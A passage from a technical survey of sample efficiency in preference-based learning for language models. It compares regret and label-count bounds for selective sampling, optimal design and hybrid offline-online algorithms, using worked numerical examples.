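The first player maximizes V and the second minimizes it. The game has a unique equilibrium, and both players use the same policy in it, the Nash policy π_N. Neither can do better by switching to another policy. It satisfies

π_N(a|x) ∝ π_ref(a|x) · exp(η · P(a beats π_N | x)).

A response's chance of beating the Nash policy π_N replaces its reward. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 0.9, and π_ref is uniform, the Nash policy gives each response a third of the time, and every response beats it half the time. A policy that always gives a would lose to c 90% of the time. A policy's shortfall is the equilibrium value of V minus the policy's value against its strongest opponent.

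Win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so Nash policies also stay within a factor of e^η of π_ref. Wu and colleagues' greedy algorithm fits a preference model by maximum likelihood, then draws one response from the resulting Nash policy and the other from π_ref. They proved the first logarithmic regret bound for general preferences, improving on the √T bound that earlier work implied. Their bound also contains the factor (η · e^(3η) + η³ · e^(9η)) · d.

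The strongest opponent may give different responses from the ones the learner has seen, which makes the analysis harder than with a reward. Wang and colleagues show that the shortfall is nevertheless at most 2η · e^η times the mean squared error of the fitted win probabilities on pairs with one response from the learner's policy and one from π_ref. Those are the pairs that the algorithm has labelled. The regret is then of order

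η · e^(3η) · log T · log(NT/δ),

with no eluder dimension. The factor e^(3η) is about 20 at η = 1 and 10¹³ at η = 10. A bonus-based algorithm again achieves min(ηd, √(dT)) up to logarithms, so weak regularization favours bonuses here too. Lee, Hong and colleagues also prove polylogarithmic regret for greedy sampling with preferences that can be cyclic, but they assume a bilinear preference model and good coverage of its features.

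Offline, Wu and colleagues guarantee a shortfall of at most ε with

8η · (e^(2η) + 4η² · e^(8η)) · C · log(N/δ) / ε

labels. Even at η = 1, this is almost 800 times their requirement under the Bradley–Terry model. They describe the condition on C as single-policy coverage, but the data have to cover pairs in which both responses come from π_ref. Such data also cover every candidate Nash policy, because none gives a response more than e^η times as often as π_ref does. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with Huang and colleagues' proof that covering one good policy is not enough when preferences can be cyclic.

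Coverage of π_ref is easier to check than coverage of an unknown equilibrium. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* uses a similar condition for games with m players and numerical rewards. The data must cover every case where one player deviates and the others follow their reference policies. The learner knows those policies, so it can estimate the coverage from the data. The shortfall again shrinks as 1/n without pessimism, but the bound contains a factor of e^(ηm).

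## Can a learner decline most labels without losing performance?

Most of the online learners described so far request a label in every round, even when they could predict the answer. In selective sampling, the learner sees each pair before deciding whether to request a label. The idea comes from classification, where choosing which examples to label can exponentially reduce the number of labels needed.

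### Finding a threshold

Suppose each prompt comes with a number x between 0 and 1 that measures how much physics the reader knows. Readers below an unknown threshold prefer the simple explanation a, and readers above it prefer the textbook paragraph b. If labels contain no noise, a learner that labels random prompts needs about 1/ε of them to place the threshold within ε, because few random prompts fall close to it. A learner that chooses its prompts can use binary search, labelling the middle prompt and discarding half the remaining range each time. *Activized Learning* (2011) shows that log₂(m) + 1 chosen labels then locate the threshold as accurately as m random ones, so 11 labels can replace 1,024.

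This saving disappears if readers near the threshold hardly care which response they get. Suppose labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and b's reward exceeds a's by x − θ, where θ is the threshold. The information about θ in one label is the slope of the logistic function at x − θ, which is at most 1/4. Estimating θ with a standard error of 0.01 therefore takes at least about 40,000 labels, compared with seven for noiseless binary search. Choosing the prompts hardly helps, because the slope stays between 0.197 and 0.25 over the whole range, so random prompts need at most 27% more labels than the best possible choice.

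*Interactive Machine Learning* (Yinglun Zhu, 2023) describes a general lower bound of order 1/ε² labels. The proof uses only one possible question, whose two answers are almost equally likely, so choosing questions cleverly cannot help.

A gap between the best and second-best response restores much of the saving. Suppose b leads by Δ = 0.5 everywhere above the threshold and a leads by 0.5 everywhere below it. The better response then wins 62% of the time, and a majority vote over 177 labels settles each step of the binary search with 99.5% confidence. Ten steps use 1,770 labels and place the threshold within 0.001. With random prompts, one in a thousand falls in an interval of that width, so collecting 177 labels there takes about 177,000 labels in total. The number of labels per step grows as 1/Δ², but the number of steps is still log(1/ε). *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning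 through Abstention* (2021) discusses algorithms that extend such savings to many other classifiers when every label probability stays at least a fixed distance from ½.

### The selective sampling rule

In preference learning, the learner computes its uncertainty about which of its two proposed responses the annotator would prefer. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold Γ, the learner requests the label and refits its reward estimate. Otherwise it acts on its current estimate without updating it.

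For linear rewards, the uncertainty about a pair with feature difference z is √(zᵀM⁻¹z), as in DEPO's bonus, where the matrix M is built from the pairs labelled so far. If each pair's uncertainty is measured when the learner requests its label, a standard inequality limits the sum of the squared uncertainties to about 2d times a logarithmic factor. Each squared uncertainty exceeds Γ², so the learner can request only about 2d/Γ² labels, times a logarithmic factor, however many rounds it runs.

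### APPO: a threshold set by the gap

Ji and colleagues build on this limit in an algorithm called APPO. The learner draws the second response uniformly from a list of A candidate responses. It then chooses the first response to have the highest optimistic lead over the second. The optimistic lead is the estimated lead plus w times the uncertainty, where the confidence width w is of order κ√d.

When the uncertainty is at most Γ, the first response falls short of the best one by at most 2wΓ, because its optimistic lead is at least the best response's true lead and exceeds its own true lead by at most 2wΓ. Ji and colleagues assume that, for every prompt, every suboptimal response falls short by at least Δ. If Γ is slightly below Δ/(2w), the shortfall in an unlabelled round is smaller than Δ, so it must be zero.

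All the regret then comes from the labelled rounds. Substituting this Γ into the limit on the number of labels gives on the order of κ²d²/Δ² labels, and the regret is of order κ²d²/Δ. Neither bound grows with T. Ji and colleagues treat κ as a constant and write the bounds as d²/Δ² and d²/Δ.

The proof has a gap. Its limit on the number of label requests assumes that the labelled pair is the uncertain pair that triggered the request, but the published algorithm replaces the first response with a draw from a separate policy just before requesting the label. Labelling the original pair fixes this, and both bounds then follow from the argument above.

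APPO's regret also leaves out the second response, which remains a random draw in every round. If users had to accept that response half the time, regret would grow in proportion to T.

### AURORA: buying labels while the winner is undecided

APPO needs to know Δ to set its threshold. AURORA, an algorithm from *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023), does not. It keeps every preference function consistent with the labels and lists the responses that are best under at least one of them. If the list has one entry, the learner gives that response and requests no label. Otherwise it draws two responses from the list and requests a comparison. The draws are uniform until the estimated regret reaches the order of √T, after which they favour responses that look good.

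When the list has a second entry, that response is at least as good as the truly best one under some plausible function, although it is actually worse by at least the gap, Δ. The plausible functions therefore differ by at least Δ on this pair, and the eluder dimension limits how often that can happen.

The theorem assumes that preferences contain no cycles, that the function class includes the true preferences, and that every prompt has a unique best response with a lead of at least Δ. The prompts can arrive in any order, even one an adversary chooses. With high probability, and up to logarithms,

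- the regret is at most the smaller of √(ALT) and A²L²d/Δ;
- the number of labels is at most the smaller of T and A³L³d²/Δ².

Here d is the eluder dimension and L measures how hard the preference function is to fit. L is about log N for a class of N functions and of order d for linear rewards. Ji and colleagues omit L when they quote AURORA's label count as A³d²/Δ². With L included, the count for linear rewards is A³d⁵/Δ². The theorem also can't be applied to all possible texts because of the factor A³, though it could apply to a short list of candidates. Sekhari and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on A can be improved.

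The dependence on Δ is close to optimal. Sekhari and colleagues prove that any algorithm with worst-case regret of order √(AT) must request on the order of A/Δ² labels on some problem with gap Δ = √(A/T). At that gap, A/Δ² equals T, the number of rounds. With two responses and a million rounds, the gap is about 0.0014. A learner can decline most labels on easy problems, but it cannot decline most labels on every problem and still keep the best worst-case regret.

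For tasks with H steps, Sekhari and colleagues run one copy of AURORA per step, which multiplies both bounds by H. The expert compares two actions by how well the expert would do after each. These comparisons can reveal a better action than the one the expert would have taken, so the learner can outperform the expert.

### Trading labels for regret without a gap

If there is no gap, the learner can choose a tolerable shortfall ε and use it in place of Δ in APPO's threshold. It then loses at most ε in each unlabelled round and requests on the order of κ²d²/ε² labels. Selective sampling does not improve the usual 1/ε² rate in this case, but it lets the learner stop requesting labels once its estimates are good enough.

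Wu and Sun work out this trade-off in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*. Their algorithm adds random noise to the fitted reward instead of an exploration bonus, with more noise in poorly measured directions, and adopts the best policy for the noisy reward. It then pairs a response from this policy with one from the previous round's policy. It requests a label only if the reward gap between the two responses differs by more than Γ, on average, between two rewards drawn from the same noise distribution. For linear rewards, this average is about 1.13 · s · √(zᵀM⁻¹z), where s is the scale of the noise, so the test is the same as APPO's up to a constant factor. The algorithm runs in polynomial time even for certain multi-step tasks, whereas AURORA has to search over all plausible functions.

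In a one-step problem, Wu and Sun bound the number of labels by γ⁴d⁴/Γ², where γ² is κ plus the squared maximum length of the weight vector. The limit on label requests described earlier appears to give γ²d²/Γ², and they acknowledge that their bound's dependence on d may be loose.

Ignoring factors other than T, a threshold of T^(−s), with s between 0 and ½, gives regret of order T^(1−s) and uses on the order of T^(2s) labels. Sekhari and colleagues proved that no algorithm can achieve a better trade-off in T. For a million rounds and s = 1/3, both expressions equal 10,000. A simpler learner could get about the same result by labelling 10,000 random pairs and then stopping, provided those pairs cover the features well. Selective sampling has an advantage when more labels are available. With 63,000 labels, the formula gives a regret of about 4,000, while the simpler learner could incur a regret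 of up to 63,000 in its random rounds alone.

Wu and Sun also give a version for general reward classes, whose guarantee holds on average over a prior distribution of problems. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) combines randomized exploration with choosing comparisons in batches. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) studies choosing informative pairs and gives a label bound that adapts to the difficulty of the problem.

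### Regret and labels side by side

The table gives the bounds for one-step problems, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Learner | Buys a label when | Regret | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPO with Γ = 0 | always | κd√T | T |
| APPO | uncertainty exceeds about Δ/(κ√d) | κ²d²/Δ | κ²d²/Δ² |
| AURORA | several responses could be best | smaller of √(ALT) and A²L²d/Δ | smaller of T and A³L³d²/Δ² |
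| Wu and Sun | sampled rewards disagree by more than Γ | Γ√d · T + γd³√T + γ³d^8.5 | γ⁴d⁴/Γ² |

The regret of the other two algorithms counts both responses, while APPO's does not. Wu and Sun's last regret term does not grow with T, but it contains d^8.5, which is already about 300 million for d = 10.

The bounds also assume different reward ranges. AURORA's analysis assumes reward differences of at most 1, which makes κ about 5, while APPO's allows differences up to 2, which makes κ about 9.5. The κ² factor in APPO's label count grows exponentially with the range. GINOP, the algorithm of Ben Yahmed and colleagues, limits the effect of κ on regret but requests a label in every round.

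### When does the label count stop growing?

Take APPO with d = 10 features and κ = 9.5. The bound κ²d²/Δ² allows about 36,000 labels for Δ = 0.5, whatever the value of T. The table shows what share of the rounds the learner may have to label:

| Δ | Label bound | T = 10,000 | T = 1 million | T = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36,000 | all | 3.6% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 910,000 | all | 91% | 0.9% |
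| 0.05 | 3.6 million | all | all | 3.6% |

For Δ = 0.5, the bound on the number of labels is larger than the number needed to label every round until round 36,000. The regret bound κ²d²/Δ, about 18,000 here, is also larger than κd√T until that round. The gap assumption therefore improves neither bound in a shorter run.

These figures omit large constants. With weights of length at most 2, feature differences of length at most 1 and δ = 0.05, the formulas in Ji and colleagues' proof allow about 5 trillion labels for Δ = 0.5. Solving the underlying inequalities without the proof's simplifications lowers this to about 100 million. The bound also grows with the number of features, d. With d = 4,096, κ²d²/Δ² is about 1.5 billion even for Δ = 1, whereas zephyr-7b-beta's dataset had 62,000 comparisons.

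### When the gap or the features are wrong

In practice the learner doesn't know Δ, so APPO has to rely on a guess. If the learner assumes 0.1 and the true gap is 0.5, it may request 25 times as many labels as necessary. If it assumes 0.5 and the true gap is 0.1, it may keep giving a response that falls short by almost 0.5 and never request the label that would correct it. Regret then grows in proportion to T. Ji and colleagues suggest a grid search over values of Δ, but their theorem does not cover the labels and regret that the search would add.

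For language, the gap Δ is probably tiny. It is the smallest nonzero difference in reward between the best response to a prompt and any other response, across all prompts, so one prompt with two almost equally good top answers is enough to make it small. If a prompt has 1,000 acceptable responses with rewards spread evenly over a range of 1, Δ is about 0.001 and 1/Δ² is about a million.

AURORA's guarantee can accommodate a few such prompts. If the lead is at most ε in m rounds, Sekhari and colleagues replace Δ with ε in the label bound and add m²L/A, which grows quickly with m. With two responses (A = 2) and a million rounds, near-ties in 1% of rounds make m²/A equal to 50 million, so the bound exceeds the one million labels needed to label every round.

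The two query rules also behave differently when responses tie exactly for best. AURORA could never shorten its list to one response, so it would keep requesting labels for that prompt even though the tied responses are equally good. Its assumption of a unique best response excludes this case. APPO stops once it has measured the difference accurately enough. Yinglun Zhu proves that the same waste can occur in classification. A learner that requests a label whenever it is unsure which answer is more likely can use all B of its labels on examples where both answers are equally likely, and so equally good predictions, and still have an excess error of order 1/B. On the same problem, Zhu's algorithm reaches a much smaller error by declining to classify examples where the two answers are almost equally likely.

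APPO and the linear algorithm of Wu and Sun also need a known feature map in which the reward is linear. Suppose two responses have the same features, but one has a factual error that the features don't capture. Then z = 0 and the measured uncertainty is zero, so the learner never requests a label for the pair. If it did request labels for such pairs, a consistent preference for one response would show that the features are inadequate.

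Ji and colleagues' practical version for language models, ADPO, uses no feature map and measures confidence by the difference between DPO's implicit rewards. Their theorem does not cover this version. A small difference may come from a tie that the model has already estimated well, and a large one may come from a confident mistake, which ADPO then uses as a training label.

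## How should a fixed label budget be spread over prompts and pairs?

Suppose a team has 100,000 prompts with several responses each and a budget of 5,000 labels. No user sees the responses during labelling, so only the quality of the final policy or reward model matters. Comparing two bad answers does no harm if the label is informative. The learner can search the whole pool before choosing which pairs to label, whereas in selective sampling it has to decide whether to label each pair as it arrives.

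### Optimal design

Statisticians call this problem optimal experimental design. Take linear rewards, and let z be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in a comparison. If the learner spends a share q_z of its T labels on comparison z, the information matrix is

M = Σ q_z · z zᵀ.

M is the matrix Σ from the offline bounds, except that the learner now chooses it. When the two rewards in every comparison are close, the slope of the logistic function is about 1/4, and the variance of the estimated reward difference for z is about 4 · zᵀM⁻¹z / T.

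A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of M, which minimizes the volume of the confidence region for the unknown weights. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest zᵀM⁻¹z in the pool, which belongs to the comparison the learner has measured least precisely. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two criteria have the same solutions, and that the largest zᵀM⁻¹z at a solution is d, the number of features.

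Two facts explain the equivalence. First, the average of zᵀM⁻¹z, weighted by the shares q_z, always equals d, so the largest value cannot be below d. Second, moving a little of the budget to comparison z changes the logarithm of the determinant at the rate zᵀM⁻¹z − d, so as long as some comparison has a value above d, giving it a little more of the budget raises the determinant. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm uses this second fact by repeatedly moving some of the budget to the comparison with the largest value. However large the pool, some optimal design uses at most d(d+1)/2 comparisons.

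Suppose, for example, that the two features are simplicity and correctness, each on a continuous scale. Two comparisons differ mainly in simplicity, z₁ = (1, 0.25) and z₂ = (1, −0.25), and a third differs only in correctness, z₃ = (0, 1). With equal shares of the budget, M is diagonal with entries 2/3 and 3/8, and the values of zᵀM⁻¹z are 1.67, 1.67 and 2.67. The third comparison is therefore the most uncertain. Raising its share from 1/3 to 7/15, and splitting the rest equally between the other two, changes the entries of M to 8/15 and 1/2, and all three values become 2. This is optimal because the largest value cannot be below d, which is 2 here.

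| Sampling | Shares | Largest zᵀM⁻¹z | Labels for a standard error of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal design | 4/15, 4/15, 7/15 | 2 | 800 |
| Equal shares | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2.67 | 1,070 |
| Random draws from a pool where z₃ is rare | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 12.3 | 4,900 |

The optimal design needs only 25% fewer labels than equal shares. But sampling prompts uniformly reproduces the proportions of the pool, so if only 2% of prompts test correctness, uniform sampling needs six times as many labels as the optimal design.

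### A rare prompt that uniform sampling misses

Das and colleagues construct an extreme case with a pool of N prompts, two responses per prompt, and a budget T far smaller than N. The feature difference between the two responses is (1, 0) for N − 1 ordinary prompts and (−1/2, √3/2) for one rare prompt. The true weights are α · (1/2, √3/2), so the first response scores α/2 higher on every prompt.

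Uniform sampling will probably miss the rare prompt. If it does and every label is correct, maximum likelihood over weights of length at most α gives (α, 0), the longest vector in the only direction covered by the labels. These weights rank the responses correctly for every ordinary prompt but wrongly for the rare one, where the policy's shortfall is α/2. With α = 2 log(N − 1), wrong labels are so unlikely that this failure has probability at least 1 − 2T/N. For N = 10,000 and T = 100, the shortfall on the rare prompt is 9.2 with probability at least 98%.

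A learner that labels one comparison of each kind gets two correct labels with probability at least 1 − 2/N. When both are correct, its maximum likelihood estimate is, by symmetry, exactly the true weight vector. Two well-chosen labels therefore beat 100 random ones, but the random labels fail this badly only on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, their shortfall is less than 0.001.

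### Asking about the most uncertain comparison

The remedy that Das and colleagues propose, active preference optimization (APO), is different from Ji and colleagues' APPO. In each round it labels the comparison with the largest zᵀH⁻¹z in the whole pool, where

H = λI + Σ σ′(⟨θ̂, z_i⟩) · z_i z_iᵀ

sums over the comparisons labelled so far. The slope σ′ gives little weight to labels whose outcome was almost certain under the current estimate θ̂. The final policy uses the average of the estimates from all rounds. If the true weights have length at most S, its shortfall on the worst prompt is of order S^1.5 · d · √(κ/T), up to logarithms. A shortfall of ε therefore takes about κ · S³ · d²/ε² labels.

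For a single prompt and a long run, the factor √κ is avoidable when the shortfall is measured in reward instead of win probability, although Das and colleagues believe it is not. Dividing the regret bound for GINOP by T gives an average shortfall of order d/√T + κd³/T, where κ affects only the term that shrinks faster.

The practical version of APO replaces H with λI + Σ z_i z_iᵀ, which doesn't depend on the labels, so with a fixed encoder the learner could choose every comparison before receiving the first label. Each choice is in effect a Frank–Wolfe step towards the D-optimal design. This version also selects a whole batch without updating the uncertainties after each choice, so a batch can consist of near-copies of one comparison. An optimal design avoids this by dividing the whole batch among comparisons.

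APO can use labels to compare two poor responses just because their order is uncertain. AE-Borda, the algorithm in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, targets uncertainty about the best response. It scores each response by its probability of beating a randomly chosen one and keeps upper and lower bounds on that score. It then picks the prompt with the largest gap between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound. This gap is small when a prompt has one clearly best response with a well-measured score, even if the scores of the poor responses are uncertain.

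On the chosen prompt, AE-Borda compares a random response with the one that has the highest upper limit. For linear functions, the shortfall on the worst prompt is of order L · d · log T/√T, where L is the largest ratio of a shortfall in reward to the corresponding shortfall in score. Random opponents can make L large. For example, if two good responses have rewards 5 and 5.5 higher than typical responses do, their scores differ by only 0.0026, so L is at least about 190. The theorem also requires the reward and the score to belong to the same class of functions. Das and colleagues point out that this generally fails under the Bradley–Terry model, because the score isn't linear in the features when the reward is.

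### How good is a design fixed in advance?

Waiting for each label before choosing the next comparison is impractical with human annotators. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies a learner that chooses every comparison before it sees any label. Its method, ODPO, computes an approximately G-optimal design, which sets the share of labels for each pair in the pool. It then requests labels in those proportions and fits the reward model once.

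As in the offline bounds, the shortfall is at most the error in the weights, measured relative to the labelled data, times the uncertainty of a pair. The error is of order √d, and the design keeps the uncertainty √(zᵀV⁻¹z) at about √(d/T), where V is λI plus the sum of z zᵀ over all labelled pairs. The shortfall on the worst prompt is therefore of order d/√T, up to logarithms, regardless of the number of prompts or responses. Reducing it to ε takes about d²/ε² labels.

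Scheid and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order d/√T for d ≥ 16 and T ≥ d². In their hard problem, the responses fill a d-dimensional cube and each weight is ±√(d/T). A label on any pair gives so little information about the sign of one weight that, after T labels, the learner still has a constant chance of getting that sign wrong. Because this holds for every pair, the argument also covers learners that choose each comparison after seeing the earlier answers. So in the worst case, adapting to the answers can improve only constant and logarithmic factors.

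The explicit upper bound has large constants. For d = 100, it falls below 2, the largest possible shortfall in this setting, only after about 33 million labels. The condition T ≥ d² is also demanding for language-model features, since d = 4,096 requires almost 17 million labels.

The hard problem also has far more responses than a real pool, since a cube has 2^d corners. For a pool of P comparisons, a fixed design can do better. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* uses a confidence bound that applies to one comparison at a time. Combining it with a G-optimal design and requiring it to hold for the whole pool gives an error of order √(κd · log(P/δ)/T), once T exceeds a multiple of κd². For small ε, this replaces d² in the label count with d · log(P/δ). Choosing comparisons in advance has an advantage here, because the bound is valid only if the choice does not depend on the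 labels.

The learner needs to see the pool of prompts before it starts collecting labels. Scheid and colleagues show that if prompts arrive one at a time in an order chosen by an adversary, no algorithm can guarantee a small shortfall on the worst prompt. In their example, every prompt except the last provides information about one feature. The last prompt depends entirely on a different feature, and the learner has only one label left to measure it. A learner that knew the pool could save half its labels for the last prompt.

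### Common and rare prompts

If the goal is a low average shortfall over users, common prompts deserve more labels than rare ones, but not in proportion to their frequency. Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2026), in *Active Context Selection Improves Simple Regret in Contextual Bandits*, work out the balance for k unrelated kinds of prompt and numerical ratings. Let p_j be the frequency of kind j and q_j its share of the ratings. The error on each kind shrinks with the square root of its number of ratings, so the average shortfall is proportional to

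Σ p_j/√q_j.

The minimum is at q_j proportional to p_j^(2/3), which lies between the natural frequencies and equal shares. Suppose one kind of prompt accounts for 90% of use and 99 others share the remaining 10% equally. The common kind should then get 48% of the ratings. Compared with rating random prompts, this allocation reduces the shortfall by a factor of 1.5, as much as collecting 2.3 times as many ratings would.

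The shortfall falls by at most a factor of order k^(1/4), as much as collecting √k times as many ratings would achieve, and does not fall at all when all kinds are equally common. Shahverdikondori and colleagues also prove that shares fixed in advance achieve the best worst-case rate, although the learner may still adapt which responses it tests within each kind. The theorem does not cover comparisons, but the errors in estimates from comparisons shrink at the same rate when rewards are bounded, so the same shares are a reasonable choice there too.

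### A design that replaces initial coverage

The guarantee for on-policy DPO requires a first batch whose size grows with C, the reference policy's coverage of the target policy. Kim and colleagues remove this requirement by mixing on-policy pairs with pairs from a design that the learner computes before training.

Their preferential G-optimal design specifies how often to use each prompt and, for each prompt, a distribution from which to draw both responses independently. For a response with features φ, the relevant uncertainty is (φ − φ̄)ᵀV⁻¹(φ − φ̄), where φ̄ and V are the mean and covariance of the features under that distribution. A version of the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem guarantees that some distribution keeps this value at or below d for every response to the prompt. In the child's question, the design draws each of the three responses a third of the time, which gives each a value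 of 2. Under the reference policy, the best response, a, has a value of 19.

A second G-optimal design over all prompts, using the features φ − φ̄, then determines how often to use each prompt. With V now averaged over prompts in those proportions, the uncertainty is at most d² for every response to every prompt.

Training takes two rounds. In each, half the pairs come from the design and half from the current policy, and the learner minimizes the DPO loss on the new batch. The design pairs in the first round make the estimated probabilities roughly right for all responses, including those the reference policy almost never gives. The resulting policy covers π* to within a constant factor, so its responses are informative enough for an accurate fit in the second round. With β near 1/R, where R is an upper bound on the length of the weight vector, each batch needs about dR²/ε² labels, up to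 logarithmic factors. The error ε is weighted by the covariance of the target's responses, so errors in directions where those responses hardly differ add little to it.

The result holds only for ε below about 1/d, so each batch needs at least about d³R² labels. For d = 10 and R = 7, that is 49,000 labels, ignoring constants. The on-policy theorem requires batches of order C · d/λ labels, where λ is the smallest variance of the target's features. With d = 10 and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 labels for C = 1,000 and 100 million for C = 10⁶.

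This approach requires a lot of computation because the learner must solve a separate design problem for every prompt before it solves the design problem over prompts. Frank–Wolfe finds an approximate solution in roughly d steps, but each step searches for the response with the largest uncertainty. For a language model, this search is feasible only over a short list of candidate texts. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the learner can avoid a separate design for every prompt.

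### What do the answers add?

Classical designs consider only how uncertain a reward difference is. But an estimated lead of 2 ± 1 already settles which response is better, and 0.1 ± 0.3 does not, even though its interval is narrower. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* builds this distinction into the design. The goal is to identify the better response in every comparison in the pool with probability at least 1 − δ, and the difficulty of a problem is

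ρ* = min over q of max over z of zᵀH(q)⁻¹z / ⟨θ*, z⟩²,

where H(q) = Σ q_z · σ′(⟨θ*, z⟩) · z zᵀ. The numerator is the G-optimal criterion with the slopes included. The denominator relaxes the accuracy requirement for comparisons with a clear winner.

The paper's main algorithm needs on the order of ρ* + κd² labels, up to logarithmic factors. A lower bound shows that any method reliable on all such problems needs at least about (8/κ) · ρ* · log(1/(2.4δ)) labels on average, so the leading term is close to optimal when κ is small.

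The best allocation depends on the unknown weights θ*, so the algorithm works in rounds. After a G-optimal first batch, it computes the allocation for its current estimate, requests labels, drops the comparisons it has settled, and halves its target error. If the smallest reward difference is 0.1, this takes about six rounds. The algorithm then requests a fresh label for every question asked after the first batch and fits the final reward to these new labels alone. The confidence bound is then valid because the choice of questions did not depend on the new labels.

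If the learner knew θ*, it could fix the best allocation in advance. Otherwise, it can use the labels it has collected to find out which comparisons are close. Suppose there are d comparisons that share no features, one with a reward difference of ε and the rest with a difference of 1. Determining which response is better takes about 1/Δ² labels when the reward difference is Δ. Any fixed allocation of T labels gives some comparison at most T/d of them, and that comparison could be the close one, so a fixed allocation needs about d/ε² labels in total. An adaptive learner can stop asking about the clear comparisons and needs only about d + 1/ε² labels.

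The paper proves the adaptive figure for a simple greedy rule, which labels the comparison with the largest confidence width minus estimated lead. It gives no guarantee for this rule on general problems. With 100 comparisons and a difference of 0.1 in the close ones, the counts without constants are:

| Close comparisons | Fixed in advance | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 199 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,090 |
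| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The last row resembles the hard problem from Scheid and colleagues, where every weight is equally small and the answers can't be used to find easy comparisons to skip.

Answers also reveal the slopes, which determine how informative each label is. A design computed in advance has to treat all labels as equally informative, which can inflate its worst-case variance by a factor of up to κ/4. This factor is 2.4 if reward differences are at most 2, and 5,500 if they can reach 10.

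The number of labels that adaptivity saves also depends on the goal. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* criticizes the worst-prompt shortfall because it ignores the order of all responses below the best, which a reward model should also get right. But requiring the correct order in every pair takes many labels when two responses are nearly tied. A difference of 0.01 takes about 10,000 labels to settle, although getting it wrong loses only 0.01 in reward. Exact ties would keep both the algorithm and AURORA running forever unless the learner sets a tolerable shortfall.

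## What does adding online queries to an existing dataset buy?

Most teams start with some labels, so they can usually keep an existing preference dataset and spend their own budget on comparisons it lacks. Information from separate batches of labels adds up, so the new labels only have to fill the important gaps.

Suppose rewards are linear in ten features and each comparison tests one of them. An existing dataset has 10,000 labels, 2,000 for each of the first five features and none for the rest. Estimating all ten weights with 2,000 labels each takes 20,000 labels from scratch, but only 10,000 new ones if we use the dataset. The existing labels alone are not enough to identify the best response if it depends on an untested feature.

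### What an old label is worth

Let u be the difference in average features between π* and π_ref, and let Λ² be the old dataset's coverage of u, as defined for offline learning. Suppose the learner adds N₁ labels to N₀ old ones, each comparing a response from π* with one from π_ref. On average these labels add at least N₁ · uuᵀ to the information matrix. Inverting the sum shows that the squared uncertainty about the reward difference is at most about

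1 / (N₀/Λ² + N₁).

The N₀ old labels are therefore equivalent to N₀/Λ² new ones. In the child's question, Λ² is 10.8 for the difference between a and c, so 1,000 labels on pairs from the reference policy are equivalent to about 93 direct comparisons of a with c, ignoring differences in slope.

*Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) gives bounds of this form for multi-step tasks with numerical rewards. The final policy's shortfall is of order 1/√(N₀/C₁ + N₁), where C₁ is a coverage coefficient. If C₁ is 1,000, then 100,000 old episodes improve this bound as much as 100 new ones. The regret over the N₁ new episodes is of order N₁/√(N₀/C₂ + N₁), where C₂ is a different coefficient, so the best old dataset for finding a good final policy may not be the best for keeping regret low.

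A single coefficient can understate a dataset's value. In the ten-feature example, Λ² is infinite whenever u involves an untested feature, so the formula assigns the old labels no value, even though they halve the number of online queries needed.

### An exploiting agent and an exploring agent

Xiong and colleagues analyse offline, hybrid and online learning in one model, with linear rewards and the KL-regularized objective. Offline, they add the KL term to the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues. Let M be the sum of zzᵀ over the old pairs plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The shortfall relative to π* is then at most

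2w · √(uᵀM⁻¹u), with w of order κ√d.

When new labels are available, each batch compares responses from two policies, the main agent and the enhancer. The main agent is the optimal policy for the maximum-likelihood reward, with no bonus or penalty added. The enhancer only has to make the comparisons informative, and its suboptimality doesn't count.

In the online version, the enhancer is the policy whose reward is most uncertain relative to the main agent's. This uncertainty is w times the square root in the offline bound, with u replaced by the difference between the two policies' average features. The enhancer must also satisfy

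β · KL(enhancer ‖ main agent) ≤ uncertainty relative to the main agent.

Xiong and colleagues explain this condition as requiring the information to justify the distance. More exactly, it is a condition that π* satisfies with high probability. Under the fitted reward, the main agent is optimal and π* falls short of it by β · KL(π* ‖ main agent). Under the true reward, π* is at least as good as the main agent. The error in the fitted reward difference must therefore be at least β · KL(π* ‖ main agent), and with high probability that error is no larger than the uncertainty.

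The enhancer has the largest uncertainty of all policies that satisfy the condition, so its uncertainty is also an upper limit on the main agent's shortfall. Each batch of labels reduces this uncertainty, and with d features it can stay large for only about d · log d batches, or 36 for d = 10. With batches of κ²d/ε² labels, at least one of the main agent's policies comes within ε of the best. The total is of order κ²d²/ε² labels, up to logarithms, with no assumption about coverage. The learner still needs a validation set to find out which of the main agent's policies is that close to the best.

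The uncertainty has no closed form for a neural network, so Xiong and colleagues suggest substitutes for the enhancer, such as another training checkpoint or the best of n responses from the main agent. The best-of-n policy's KL divergence from the main agent is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.2 for n = 8.

### What the hybrid guarantee proves

If the old dataset already covers the difference between π* and π_ref, the enhancer can simply be π_ref. One of the main agent's policies then has a shortfall of at most order

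κ√(d/m) + w · √(uᵀM⁻¹u),

where m is the batch size and M now includes both old and new labels. The new labels can only shrink the second term, but Xiong and colleagues don't prove how much. Their explicit version of the bound ignores the coverage that new labels provide, which leaves the same term as in the offline guarantee. Up to constants, the explicit hybrid bound is therefore no better than the offline one. What it does establish is that the learner can drop pessimism and use a greedy main agent.

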